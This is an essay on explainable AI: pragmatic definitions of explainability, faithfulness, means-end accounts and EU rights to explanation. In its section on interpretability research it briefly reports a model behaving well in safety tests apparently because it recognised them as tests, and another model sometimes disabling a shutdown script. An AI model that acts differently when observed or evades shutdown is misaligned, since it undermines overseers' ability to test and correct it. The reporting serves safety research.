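Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, give the most explicit definition of this kind. It has four variables:

- P is the thing that needs explaining, such as a model or a single prediction.
- S is the explainer, either a person or a program.
- A is the audience.
- C is the conversation in which someone claims that P is explainable.

Nyrup and Robinson propose that P is explainable by an explainer S to an audience A, in a context C, to the extent that S can give A the information A needs to draw the inferences about P required by the purposes salient in C. Their definition combines two ideas from philosophy of science: that explaining is something one person does for another, and that understanding is an ability to draw useful inferences. They add that without an audience and a purpose, there is no well-defined sense in which one system is more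 explainable than another.

The people discussing whether P is explainable set the purpose, and they may not include the audience. In Nyrup and Robinson's example, Mo's fridge breaks, and he says he doesn't understand it and wishes Jill were there. Whether he is right that Jill understands the fridge depends on whether she can repair it, even if she has no interest in doing so. Nyrup and Robinson see this as their main difference from Tomsett and colleagues and from Zednik, who start from what the audience wants. Under Nyrup and Robinson's definition, a regulator can say that a lender's model isn't explainable to applicants because they can't use the information to contest a refusal, even if no applicant has tried to.

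Besides secrecy, technical vocabulary and complexity, Nyrup and Robinson describe two less obvious obstacles to drawing the right inferences. Suppose a system uses camera images to predict traffic jams at a road junction, and its rule is simply that activity in certain pixels makes a jam more likely. If the pixels are scattered over several cameras, the rule means nothing to a traffic engineer because they don't match any concept she has. If they all show a car park in another part of the city, she knows what the rule refers to but not why the car park matters. If they show the turn-off to a main road that leads to the junction, she can understand why the rule works and guess that it may fail when roadworks divert the traffic. The rule is equally simple in all three cases, so counting its parameters would not reveal the difference.

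Nyrup and other colleagues revised the framework in 2026 as *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0*. The revision, described in Aarhus University's *New article by Rune Nyrup*, treats explanation as an interaction instead of a transfer of information from S to A. It covers cases as different as feature attribution, interface design and school lessons about AI. In this version, the quality of an explanation depends on technical properties such as faithfulness and on how well it fits the participants' goals, tools and circumstances. An interaction is probably closer to how people learn, since a student can ask questions and try things out. It is also harder to test, because a researcher has to evaluate a whole exchange instead of one piece of text.

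### One medical model and three jobs

Nyrup and Robinson apply their definition to a model that researchers built to predict whether patients at a military hospital in Beijing would regain consciousness after a brain injury. The model calculates a score from nine features, including the patient's age and measurements from brain scans, and uses it to classify patients as likely or unlikely to recover within 12 months. It was right for 88% of the patients in a validation set that included people from another hospital. Doctors and families may withdraw life support from someone who seems unlikely to recover. The researchers wrote that the model has good interpretability.

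For a neuroscientist who wants to build on this work, an explanation succeeds if she can say which correlations the model relies on and whether they agree with earlier findings. The model does well here because it is a linear function of nine features, which lets her see how much each one contributes, and because the features correspond to brain areas she already studies.

A medical director in another city has to decide whether to use the model now or wait for tests on local patients. For her, an explanation succeeds if it lets her predict how well the model will work in her hospital. Once researchers have local data, they could test this by comparing her prediction with the model's actual accuracy. The explanation that satisfied the neuroscientist isn't enough for her. One of the model's most important features is activity in a brain network that also varies with childhood poverty, depression,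 antidepressant use and meditation experience. If these are more common among her patients, the model may be less accurate for them, and nobody knows enough about the brain to say by how much.

A doctor treating a patient has to combine the model's prediction with other evidence. Suppose the model predicts recovery, and a blood test also finds an enzyme associated with recovery. The odds of recovery were even beforehand, the prediction multiplies them by 4, and the blood test on its own would multiply them by 3. If the enzyme comes from a separate process in the body, so that the two results are independent, the odds become 12 to 1, a 92% chance of recovery. But if the enzyme is only a by-product of the brain activity that the model already measures, the blood test may add nothing, which leaves odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. For this doctor, an explanation succeeds if patients recover about as often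 as her combined estimates predict. For that, she has to know how the two kinds of evidence are related. Nyrup and Robinson add that she probably needs practice with the model too.

So the same model, with the same facts about how it works, is explainable for research but not fully explainable for deployment or treatment. The criticism that XAI has no goal looks weak here, since each of these people has a stated outcome and a test.

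The missing knowledge in the last two cases is about brains. If neuroscientists discovered how the enzyme is related to brain activity, the model would become more explainable to the doctor, even though neither the model nor the methods for explaining it had changed. Nyrup and Robinson accept this. Their definition is a sensible way to describe what the doctor needs, but a poor standard for comparing XAI methods, because a method could fail only because of what neuroscientists don't yet know. *Explainable AI in healthcare* describes a similar gap, in which many people in healthcare want to know about causes that XAI methods often can't identify.

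Doctors need some information from outside the model's calculations, such as what data it was trained on and how well it works in practice. Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, discuss a classifier that detects skin cancer from photographs. A doctor who knows that its developers trained it mostly on light-skinned patients has a good idea of when not to rely on it, even without an explanation of any single output. Theunissen and Browning also describe a Google system for detecting eye disease that was about 90% accurate in the laboratory but often failed on the blurred and badly lit images that nurses took in practice. A heatmap for each image might not have revealed this problem. Under Nyrup and Robinson's definition, such background information can count as part of an explanation, because the information only has to support the right inferences.

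### A comforting falsehood

Nyrup and Robinson discuss a case in which the model predicts that a patient won't wake up, and his relatives, who believe in astrology, ask why. The only purpose of the conversation is to help them tell a coherent story about his illness, whether or not it is true. Someone tells them that the position of the stars explains the prediction. Nyrup and Robinson admit that their definition makes this a good explanation in that context.

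Nyrup and Robinson don't think this matters much, because people nearly always want a story to be true as well as coherent, and the astrological one then fails. Critics can also object to the purpose, since giving relatives only a coherent story is paternalistic and possibly manipulative. Nyrup and Robinson consider this a stronger criticism than refusing to call the story an explanation. They also doubt that requiring the story to be true would help, because a believer in astrology would insist that it is.

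Their doubt about a truth requirement is unconvincing here. It may be impossible to persuade a believer that the stars don't influence illness, but the relatives asked about a computer program's prediction. Anyone with access to the program can see that none of its nine inputs is the position of a star.

Nyrup and Robinson could also have excluded the astrological story by keeping the word "competently" in their final definition. They first describe a good explanation as one that lets the audience draw inferences "competently". If competent people mostly reach true conclusions about P, the story fails, because relatives who believe it will wrongly infer that the prediction would have been different under other stars.

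The case adapts an objection that the philosophers Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon made in 1987 to Bas van Fraassen's pragmatic theory of explanation. According to van Fraassen, an explanation answers a why-question, which has three parts: the fact to be explained, a set of alternatives to it, and a relevance relation that determines which kinds of fact count as an answer. The context supplies all three. Kitcher and Salmon objected that the theory puts no limits on the relevance relation. For any fact and any other true statement, someone can choose a relation that makes the statement relevant, so the theory allows anything to explain anything.

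In the coma example, the fact is that the model predicted no recovery, the alternative is that it predicted recovery, and the relation is astral influence. The answer might be "Saturn was in Pisces on the day of the scan", which could be true. A rule that every statement in an explanation must be true would therefore allow this answer, even though it falsely suggests that Saturn affected the prediction.

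Räz separates two ways in which explanations can depend on context. If someone asks why Adam ate the apple and stresses "Adam", they want to know why nobody else ate it. If they stress "apple", they want to know why he didn't eat something else. Räz accepts that context helps determine what the question is, but he objects to the idea that it also determines which answers are acceptable. If a loan applicant asks which small changes would have reversed a refusal, the answer has to come from facts about the lender's model, whoever is asking.

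### What a faithfulness condition would have to require

The definition could be repaired by requiring an explanation to be faithful to the model, but strict faithfulness would exclude some useful explanations. A looser condition could allow a simplified surrogate if correcting its errors wouldn't change the answers to any what-if questions its users need to ask. But relatives who only want a coherent story don't need to ask any such questions, so the story about Saturn would also be allowed. A faithfulness condition that depends on the explanation's purpose can't exclude an explanation whose purpose has nothing to do with truth.

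Some minimum must apply whatever the purpose. One version is that an explanation must not lead its audience to false beliefs about what the output depended on. This excludes the story about Saturn, and it excludes telling a loan applicant that income had an effect of 0 without making clear that this is the effect of changing income alone. It permits simplifications as long as the audience knows they are simplifications, which is also Räz's minimal requirement for using them. Researchers can test whether an explanation meets this minimum by asking people what they think would have changed the output, then running the model to check.

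Nyrup and Robinson might object that a faithfulness condition is too strict, because they want to leave room for the view that a meaningful story can matter more than an accurate one to someone who is dying. But the condition is compatible with that view. It only implies that a doctor who tells a meaningful but inaccurate story is comforting the family, not explaining the prediction. Whether she should comfort them or explain is then an ethical question, and Nyrup and Robinson want people to discuss such questions openly.

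The 2026 revision of their framework counts faithfulness toward the quality of an explanation but sets no minimum, so a very good fit with people's goals might still make up for a lack of faithfulness. *Evaluating Explainability*, a framework for medical imaging from the US Food and Drug Administration (which doesn't represent the agency's policy), comes closer to setting one. Evaluators apply its four criteria in order: consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness. They therefore check whether an explanation matches the model (fidelity) before they ask whether it helps anyone.

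With the minimum in place, Kitcher and Salmon's objection to role-relative definitions loses most of its force, because the model determines what its output depended on, and nobody can change that by choosing a different relevance relation. The two values of −1/2, the counterfactual and the sufficient reasons for the refused loan are all faithful to the lender's model, and which one to give still depends on what the applicant wants to know. But choosing among a few true answers is much less worrying than being free to cite irrelevant facts about Saturn.

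### Is explainability still objective?

Räz sees two threats to the objectivity of explanations. They may depend too much on the recipient, in the extreme case on the recipient's mood, and they may not be true. A faithfulness condition addresses the second threat and part of the first, because an explanation that misdescribes the model fails the condition even if the recipient likes it.

A definition of explanation still depends on what people can grasp. Räz observes that in science, the scientific community decides whether an explanation is graspable, so the limits of one reader don't matter much. Patients and loan applicants have no such community, and what they can follow varies from person to person. A definition that mentions the audience has to allow for this variation.

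Whether an explanation succeeds can depend on who asks and why, and still be a matter of fact. Nyrup and Robinson compare "explainable" with "tall". A height of 180 cm is tall for a miner and short for a basketball player, and anyone can confirm both by measuring. Similarly, an explanation may help a cardiologist predict a model's mistakes but be useless to her patient, and a researcher can test whether it helps each of them.

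A harder problem is that the truer an explanation is, the harder it tends to be to understand. The complete history of an output would include the whole model, its training and all its training data, and nobody could take it in. Experts therefore give other people a sketch. Like a surrogate model, a sketch may mislead without a list of its inaccuracies and be too long with one. Räz suggests that experts could guide each person through the differences that matter for that person's goals, but he notes that this takes much more work than giving everyone the same sketch. Requiring explanations to be faithful makes the problem worse, since it rules out the sketches that are easiest to understand. For some models and audiences, no explanation may be both faithful enough and simple enough. The definition would then imply that the model isn't explainable to those people, which seems right.

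### Roles don't determine needs

Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, criticise lists of roles for combining what people know with what they need, since the two vary separately. Some lists put doctors and patients in the same category because both use a model's output, although they need very different explanations. People in different roles may also need the same thing. Activists as well as developers may want to check a model for errors, and lawyers and judges, as well as the person affected, may want to contest a decision. A person's needs can also change within one role, for example as a doctor becomes more familiar with a system.

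Tomsett and colleagues themselves couldn't agree on who the executor is when a system recommends a medical treatment. The doctor chooses which options to offer and is responsible for them, but the patient makes the final choice, and a parent or guardian may have to make it for a child. Zednik recognises that two people with the same role may need different explanations because of their background knowledge, training or preferences, but he sets these differences aside.

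Suresh and colleagues describe people separately by what they know and what they need, instead of by role. They distinguish formal, practical and personal knowledge, each of which may concern machine learning, the subject matter of the data, or the wider social setting. A loan applicant may know nothing about machine learning but a lot about how hard it is to find work after prison, and that knowledge could help reveal a mistake in the lender's model.

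One framework arranges people's needs for explanation in three levels. The top level has two long-term goals, understanding the model and trusting it. The middle level has seven objectives: improving a model, complying with rules, acting on an output, justifying an action, finding out how one's data are used, learning about a subject, and contesting a decision. The bottom level consists of tasks, such as judging whether one prediction is reliable. One task can serve several objectives. A doctor may judge a prediction's reliability to decide on a treatment, and a patient's lawyer may do the same to challenge that decision.

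This criticism seems correct, and requiring explanations to be faithful would not answer it, since a perfectly faithful explanation may still give people something they don't need. But it counts against Zednik's matching much more than against Nyrup and Robinson, who specify the audience and the purpose separately. The medical director and the treating doctor in their example could be the same physician, who wants explanations for different purposes at different times.

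Suresh and colleagues also concede that the two long-term goals are difficult to define precisely, and they don't expect future methods to achieve them directly. In their view, only the objectives and tasks are specific enough to aim at. This matters for Páez's argument because, if they are right, researchers can work on the parts of XAI that people can test even if they disagree about what understanding is.

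### One goal or a list of goals

Even a complete set of roles, needs and tests might be only a list of goals. Pairing Tomsett and colleagues' six roles with Suresh and colleagues' seven objectives gives 42 combinations, though some are unlikely, and people's knowledge varies within each. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* reports that researchers also describe audiences differently, some by expertise in AI and others by social role.

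Nyrup and Robinson reply that a single definition underlies all the combinations. This is true in the sense that "tall" has a single definition, roughly "above the usual height for things of its kind". But nobody could set out to make something tall without knowing what kind of thing it was. Similarly, a research group can aim to make the coma model explainable to doctors who are choosing treatments, but it can't aim for explainability alone. Researchers can therefore use the definition to write well-defined goals, though whether that is enough for a foundation is a further question. Páez's charge fails against a project whose goal is specified in this way. It still applies when researchers promise to make models "more explainable" without saying to whom or for what.

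Having many goals isn't a defect in itself. Medicine has a purpose even though doctors use different tests to tell whether a broken leg has healed and whether an infection has cleared. But to rank a method that helps applicants against one that helps regulators, someone would have to decide how much each group's needs matter, and the definition leaves that open by design.

This neutrality leaves open who chooses the audience and the purpose. Tomsett and colleagues point out that a lender may worry that applicants will game a model they understand too well, while applicants want to know how to get a better score. Suresh and colleagues cite a finding that many organisations say they want explanations to give users insight, but that only their own developers use them. A lender whose developers can debug its model could truthfully call the model explainable, if the audience is its developers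 and the purpose is debugging. An applicant who reads this claim on the lender's website would probably take it to mean something else.

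## Explanation as a means to other ends

Some philosophers think explainable AI (XAI) needs no goal of its own, because explanations matter only for what they bring about. A loan applicant, for example, wants a loan, a fair decision or a chance to correct a mistake, and probably has no interest in explanations for their own sake. On this view, people should state the result they want and look for the best way to achieve it, whether or not that involves an explanation. If this is right, Páez's complaint matters much less, because researchers could judge a method by its results without first working out what understanding is.

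### Krishnan's argument

The philosopher Maya Krishnan defended this view in 2020. As Pedeferri summarises it in *Against Interpretability* (2021), her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Words such as "interpretable" and "explainable" have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms. Defining an interpretable system as one that people can understand only moves the problem to "understand". It also leaves open whether they have to understand the prediction, the process behind it, or the reasons that would justify it.
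2. People mostly ask for interpretability because they want something else, such as decisions that are justified or don't discriminate.
3. They can often get those things in ways that involve nothing like an interpretation of the algorithm.

Krishnan concludes that people should discuss these further aims directly wherever they can. If they insist on interpretability, they mistake one possible solution for the problem and may overlook better ones.

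She also separates causes from justifications. Someone who wants to know why a person gave a certain answer doesn't want to hear which of that person's neurons fired. Similarly, a researcher could trace every step by which a network refused a loan without giving any justification for the refusal.

The conclusion doesn't need the first step, which repeats the complaint that the word "explanation" is ambiguous. Even if everyone agreed on a definition, people might still want explanations only for the sake of fairness. The first step also creates a problem for the third. Suppose an auditor compares how often a lender refuses women and men with similar finances. This audit uses only outcomes, so it clearly checks for discrimination without an explanation. A second auditor changes the sex on each application form, leaves everything else alone and runs the model again. If some decisions change,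 the auditor has found discrimination, but has also produced a set of counterfactual explanations. Krishnan thinks nobody has the definition needed to decide whether this second audit is an alternative to XAI or an example of it.

She could reply that it doesn't matter what anyone calls the second audit as long as it finds discrimination. That seems right, but a more serious problem is that an audit only finds faults that someone thought to look for. Nobody would have thought to check whether a model predicts a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients because they have asthma. If, as Lipton argued, people ask for explanations when they can't write down everything they want, telling them to state their aims directly won't always help.

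Krishnan's advice works better where people can name their aims. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, takes a similar approach to medicine. He holds that opacity is a problem only to the extent that it may stop a model from working on new patients or doctors from making good decisions with it. He compares XAI with two rival strategies, relying on evidence that the model is reliable and building a readable model from the start. A hospital could test all three against the same two aims. Krishnan writes that she has not made a decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability.

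### From algorithm to trust

Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024), in *What do algorithms explain?*, criticise a pattern of reasoning that they find throughout the XAI literature. A researcher points out that a model lacks some capability, such as interpretability, and presents an algorithm that is supposed to supply it. The capability is then supposed to produce something people care about, usually trust. Nobody sets out this reasoning in full, so Renftle and colleagues reconstruct it. Applied to a refused loan, the reasoning is that the model is explainable to the loan officer, so the officer can justify the refusal to the applicant, who finds the justification convincing and therefore trusts the model.

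Explainability is neither sufficient nor necessary for trust. A loan officer may explain accurately that the model refuses anyone with a recent default, and the applicant may still distrust the model because they think the rule is terrible. People can also come to trust a model without any explanation, because it has worked well in the past or because they trust whoever recommends it.

Renftle and colleagues would instead ask which of a user's questions an algorithm can answer. They imagine Alice, who sees that her spam filter has caught an email and is curious about it. They consider seven questions she might ask and argue that XAI algorithms really address only one.

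| Alice's question | What XAI algorithms offer, according to Renftle and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Why did the filter classify this email as spam? | No answer, because it depends on how developers trained the filter |
| How does the filter tell spam from other email? | An answer, at least in part |
| What separates the two groups in the training data? | A partial answer, as a side effect of answering the previous question |
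| How does the filter work? | No answer, because this too depends on its training |
| Does it work like my old filter? | Nothing useful, since two complex models almost never work the same way |
| Why does it disagree with me? | Nothing useful, since nobody expects a complex model to reason like Alice |
| What is the difference between spam and normal email? | No answer, because this is about the world and not the filter |

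The remaining question is how to represent a model as a simple function of "interpreted attributes", which are attributes that people can understand and talk about. This requires both approximation, which means building a surrogate model, and translation, which means connecting the numbers a model works with to words people use. If the filter receives each email as a single digit, which is 1 when the email contains the word "money", translation is trivial. If it relies on a statistical summary of the text that happens to rise with the word "money", someone has to discover this. If the summary corresponds to nothing that people have a word for, translation is impossible.

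Researchers have worked much more on approximation than on translation, but for images they probably need translation first. Any simple function of individual pixel colours will approximate a good image classifier poorly, though a simple function of shapes and objects might do better.

This is a more modest goal than trust, and researchers can test at least the approximation by measuring the surrogate's faithfulness. However, Renftle and colleagues leave it to users to decide how much faithfulness to give up for simplicity. They also dismiss Alice's first question too quickly, although they acknowledge that a counterfactual could answer it, for example by identifying a few words that, if removed, would have let the email through the filter. A refused loan applicant who asks "why?" rarely wants to hear how the developers trained the model. Renftle and colleagues bring counterfactuals back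 in by treating them as local approximations, but "you would have got the loan with a high income and no recent default" describes one other case and is hardly a function.

Their proposal makes the intermediate capability precise and leaves the further aims for later, whereas Krishnan would keep those aims and stop talking about a vague capability in between. A method could therefore answer their core question very well without benefiting anyone. They have given XAI a clearer goal of its own, but they haven't shown that it can do without further aims.

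### Matching methods to ends

Buchholz (2022), in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, tries to connect XAI's methods with its aims. He starts from the principle that someone who wants to know or understand something ought rationally to adopt certain means if and only if they further that end. On his account, XAI is the search for instruments that produce explanations of a particular topic for a particular stakeholder to achieve a particular goal. Someone choosing a method should start from the goal, work out what the stakeholder has to learn and about which topic, and then pick an instrument that provides that knowledge.

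The topic needs separate treatment because the same applicant may want to know both why the lender refused her and how the system works internally.

Buchholz applies his account to counterfactual explanations, which Wachter and colleagues wanted people to use to contest decisions and to get a better result next time. He thinks counterfactuals suit the first goal but not the second, because they ignore how one change causes others. Suppose a lender considers income and requires applicants to have spent a year in their current job. It tells an applicant, truthfully, that she would have got the loan if her income had been higher and nothing else had been different. She moves to a better-paid job and applies again, and the lender refuses her because she has only just started.

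Buchholz's conclusion that nobody should use counterfactuals for this goal is too sweeping. If an application's only flaw is a clerical error, correcting the error changes nothing else, so the counterfactual is a good guide.

Buchholz also claims that his account unifies the field, because all its methods turn out to be means to specified ends. They are, but so are the methods of carpentry and music, as his own example of using a hammer for nails and a bow for a violin sonata suggests. His account sets out what researchers have to specify, but not which explanations serve which ends. He lists LIME as an instrument for people who operate a system or act on its output because its designers intended it for users, but their intention isn't evidence that it helps. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether it does, and the results may be disappointing, as they were for heatmaps.

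Buchholz replies to Krishnan that her further aims fit into his scheme as values of g. But someone who starts from fairness and works backwards might arrive at an audit and never need an explanation. He answers that XAI is fundamentally about what people know. That describes the field correctly, but it gives no reason to choose an explanation when an audit would work better.

### The practical turn in interpretability research

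Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reached a similar view from practical experience. The team used to aim for a complete account of the computations inside neural networks. In late 2025, it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up this aim and would judge its work by what that work helps people do. The team's ultimate goal is for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) to go well. Nobody can test that directly, so the team recommends "proxy tasks", which researchers can try on today's models and score objectively. A proxy task is good if success at it would convince the team that it had come closer to the real goal.

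Their main evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, networks that extract readable features from a model's activity. The team spent much of 2024 on these and measured progress by how accurately a small number of features could reproduce the original activity. The scores improved, but it was unclear what a smaller but nonzero error meant. The team learned far more from specific tasks. For example, they predicted that a classifier built from these features would cope better with unfamiliar data, which turned out to be mostly false. They cut back the work, though they still find sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody was looking for.

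They also describe a success at Anthropic. The company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of its existing safety tests, apparently because it recognised that they were tests. Jack Lindsey's team identified a direction in the model's internal activity associated with this recognition and subtracted it. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) stressed that this simple method had worked better than more complex ones.

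Sometimes the team didn't need to look inside a model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, working through a set of maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

Researchers may get better at the proxy without getting better at what it stands for. A lie detector that only detects when a model writes "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a badly designed test and still miss serious deception. Lindsey's team points out a related weakness in the 8% figure. The direction they subtracted might also represent something to do with behaving well, in which case subtracting it could have caused some of the misbehaviour. The team doesn't think this happened, but ruling it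 out requires some understanding of what the direction represents.

In a reply called *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a researcher at OpenAI defends the original aim of full understanding. One reason is that outward behaviour may not distinguish an honest model from one pretending to be honest. Another is that people who know why a safety method works can better predict when it will stop working, which matters because future models may be very different.

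The researcher also argues that full understanding can be tested. If someone claims to know what makes a part of a network active, others can replace its real activity with what the claim predicts and see whether the network performs worse. If someone claims that a small circuit produces a behaviour, others can disable the rest of the network and check whether the behaviour remains. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest of these tests, so progress means passing gradually stricter ones. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour of a language model. The OpenAI team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, though only in models that it trained to have few connections.

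One commenter on that post doubted that anyone could take in all the detail in a large model. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) objects to the practical approach because focusing on a chosen score can replace the attempt to understand.

Both teams want safe AI and disagree about how much understanding it takes. Neither treats understanding as valuable in itself, so the dispute supports the view that explanation is a means to other ends. But the dispute also shows that explanations can be hard to judge by their results, because the results may come late and in a form nobody predicted. A commenter on the DeepMind post asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to say in advance how their theories would change the world. The DeepMind team concedes that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but expects that too many already do.

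Scientists may also want to know how neural networks work for the same reason they want to know how stars form. For them, no audit or track record can replace an explanation. Someone who thinks explanation is only a means can count scientific understanding among its ends, but research with that end would still need the account of understanding that Páez finds missing.

### What European law asks for

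The law is a good test of the means view because legislators and judges decide what an explanation is for, and engineers only have to provide it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. Buchholz complained in 2022 that neither the GDPR nor the draft AI Act specified what people should learn from this information. The Court of Justice of the European Union has since partly specified it in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025).

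The case concerned an Austrian customer, CK, whom a phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had told her that it gave certain data about her "equal weighting", and the information it provided suggested that she was creditworthy, despite the refusal. Telling the refused loan applicant that income and default history each get −1/2 would help about as little.

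The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the main purpose of the right is to let people express their view of a decision and contest it. The explanation therefore has to describe the procedure and principles the company actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It must also be concise and easy to understand, however complicated the calculation. An expert appointed in Vienna had wanted the agency to disclose its formula, along with other scores from the surrounding year so that CK could check hers. The judges ruled that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. They suggested that telling CK how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to show the information to a court or regulator, which decides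 how much the customer may see.

So listing the weights, which Erasmus and colleagues count as an explanation, would fail in this setting. The words "actually applied" also mean that the explanation must be faithful, since a convincing account of a different procedure would not satisfy them.

Engineers can test part of this. They can run the model to check a statement about how different data would have changed the result. To find out whether explanations help people contest decisions, they could put errors into volunteers' records and see whether those who receive an explanation challenge more of the errors. But the ruling doesn't set a standard for passing such a test, and it leaves the Austrian court to decide whether information about different data would be enough in CK's case. It also doesn't specify which differences a company has to mention. A lender could truthfully tell the refused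 applicant that a higher income alone would have changed nothing, without mentioning the default.

*Article 86* of the AI Act creates a second right. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this one doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so a lender can't avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

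Article 86 gives engineers a less specific target because it concerns a decision in which the model may be only one element. A loan officer might try to comply by telling the applicant that the model rated them a poor risk and that the officer then confirmed the default decision. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, sets a higher standard, under which the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. An applicant who doesn't know what produced the rating would find that difficult.

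In December 2026, the GDPR right is the safer one to rely on. The amended AI Act, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, has generally applied since 2 August 2026, and Article 86 isn't among the exceptions. But an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, including those for classifying a system as high-risk. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, these rules will apply to the types of system that Article 86 covers only from 2 December 2027. The text therefore supports two readings. A lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to. An applicant could reply that the Act already lists the systems concerned, including those that assess creditworthiness, and that legislators could have postponed Article 86 as well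 but didn't.

### Explanations that people are owed

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives a reason for this right that doesn't depend on whether an explanation changes the outcome. She argues that people have an interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent their interests and values to the institutions that make decisions about them and to pursue those interests within the institutions' rules. To do this, they have to know what the rules are and how the institutions applied them.

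Suppose a lender's model is accurate, auditors have found no discrimination, and the lender was right to refuse a certain applicant. By Krishnan's reasoning, the applicant may have little to gain from an explanation. On Vredenburgh's account, they still need one to plan for the next application or to argue that the rule is a bad one. Without it, the applicant has no say, even though the auditors have protected their interests. We would object for similar reasons to a court that convicted people on secret charges, even if it convicted only the guilty. CK also seems unlikely to have spent more than five years in legal proceedings mainly to get a €10 phone contract.

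Vredenburgh's argument still treats explanation as a means, in this case to self-advocacy. But it challenges the third step of Krishnan's argument, that people can often get what they want in other ways. If an applicant only wants an accurate decision, the system's good track record can replace an explanation, but it doesn't help them work out what to object to. The argument also suggests testing explanations by whether the people who receive them can raise relevant objections and make sensible plans.

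It is less clear that self-advocacy requires XAI. An applicant may be able to advocate for themselves quite well if they know the lender's policy, what data the lender holds and whom to complain to. They need an explanation of the model when the lender's real policy exists only in the model, as it does when developers train a network on past loans and nobody writes down a rule.

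## Mathematical definitions of explanation

When a lender's real policy exists only in a trained network, a programmer writing software to recover it needs a more exact goal than "help the applicant object". Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that the designers of popular explainable AI (XAI) methods rarely had one. These designers defined a method by the calculations it performs instead of starting from a problem that the calculations should solve. The designers of LIME, for instance, didn't specify which features it ought to highlight, so whatever it highlights is important by definition, and nobody can show that it has made a mistake.

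By contrast, everyone knows that a program that sorts names should put them in alphabetical order, and anyone can check the result without knowing how the program works.

Haufe and colleagues don't expect one formula to cover every explanation, and Páez doubts anyone will find one. Haufe and colleagues want researchers to ask people what they need to know, turn each need into a separate formal problem, and only then design a method. Researchers would then analyse the method mathematically and test it on artificial data for which they know the right answer.

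### A feature that helps without being informative

Haufe and colleagues offer the statistical association property as an example of a formal requirement. A feature attribution method has this property if every feature it marks as important is statistically associated with the target, the quantity the model should predict. A feature is associated with the target if knowing that feature alone gives some information about the target.

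Many popular methods fail this requirement in a very simple case. Suppose a model has to recover a speaker's voice from two recordings. The front microphone picks up the voice z plus a background hum n, while the rear microphone picks up only the hum:

- front recording: x1 = z + n
- rear recording: x2 = n

The voice and the hum are independent, so the rear recording alone is useless for predicting the voice. But the best model is f(x1, x2) = x1 − x2, which removes the hum and recovers the voice exactly. This model gives the front and rear recordings weights of equal magnitude, 1 and −1. Statisticians call x2 a suppressor variable, because it improves predictions by cancelling noise in another variable.

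When z = 3 and n = 2, the recordings are 5 and 2, and the model outputs 3. We can attribute this output by comparing it with the output for silence, (0, 0). Raising x1 from 0 to 5 adds 5 to the output, and raising x2 from 0 to 2 subtracts 2. The attributions are therefore 5 and −2, so the rear recording seems to matter a lot.

Haufe and colleagues believe suppressors are common in real data. For example, the risk of a disease might depend on blood pressure but not on age. Since normal blood pressure varies with age, a model could use a patient's age to work out whether their blood pressure is unusual.

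*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a noisier version of the problem, where even the best model makes some mistakes. It shows that LIME, SHAP, counterfactual explanations and several other methods all involve the suppressor whenever the noise in the two features is correlated. The suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature. An earlier simulation by the same group, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), gave similar results for many methods, but it acknowledges that it is hard to estimate how much suppressors distort explanations in practice.

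### A mistake or a true answer?

The −2 correctly describes the model's behavior. Replacing the rear recording with silence while leaving the front recording unchanged raises the output from 3 to 5. It would be a mistake to infer from this a claim about the world, namely that the hum carries information about the voice.

Some people need to know which features the model uses. A method that gave the rear recording 0 would badly mislead a developer who wants to save money by removing a microphone, because the model can't cancel the hum without that recording. Haufe and colleagues recognise that developers may want a list of every feature a model uses, but they write that the statistical association property is necessary for all the main purposes they discuss, including advice on how to change an output. That seems too strong, because a refused loan applicant may have to change whatever the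 lender's model responds to, even if it has nothing to do with whether people repay loans. The property matters much more in medicine, where changing a patient's record so that a model predicts recovery doesn't make the patient recover.

Even "the model uses this feature" is ambiguous. If the hum in the room rises from 2 to 4, the recordings become 7 and 4, and the output is still 3. The output depends on the rear recording but not on the hum, because the model uses that recording to remove the hum. Haufe and colleagues apply this to hiring. A model that gives weight to an applicant's sex may be discriminating, or it may be removing an effect of sex from another input, such as a biased test score. A regulator who sees only the weight can't tell which it is doing. This is their most convincing example, since a regulator could easily ban the correction and keep the biased score.

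The example also shows a limit of readable models. Even in a model as simple as x1 − x2, people can misunderstand what the −1 means if they don't know how the recordings were produced. If x1 and x2 had been independent measurements, the same weights would have combined two pieces of information instead of cancelling noise.

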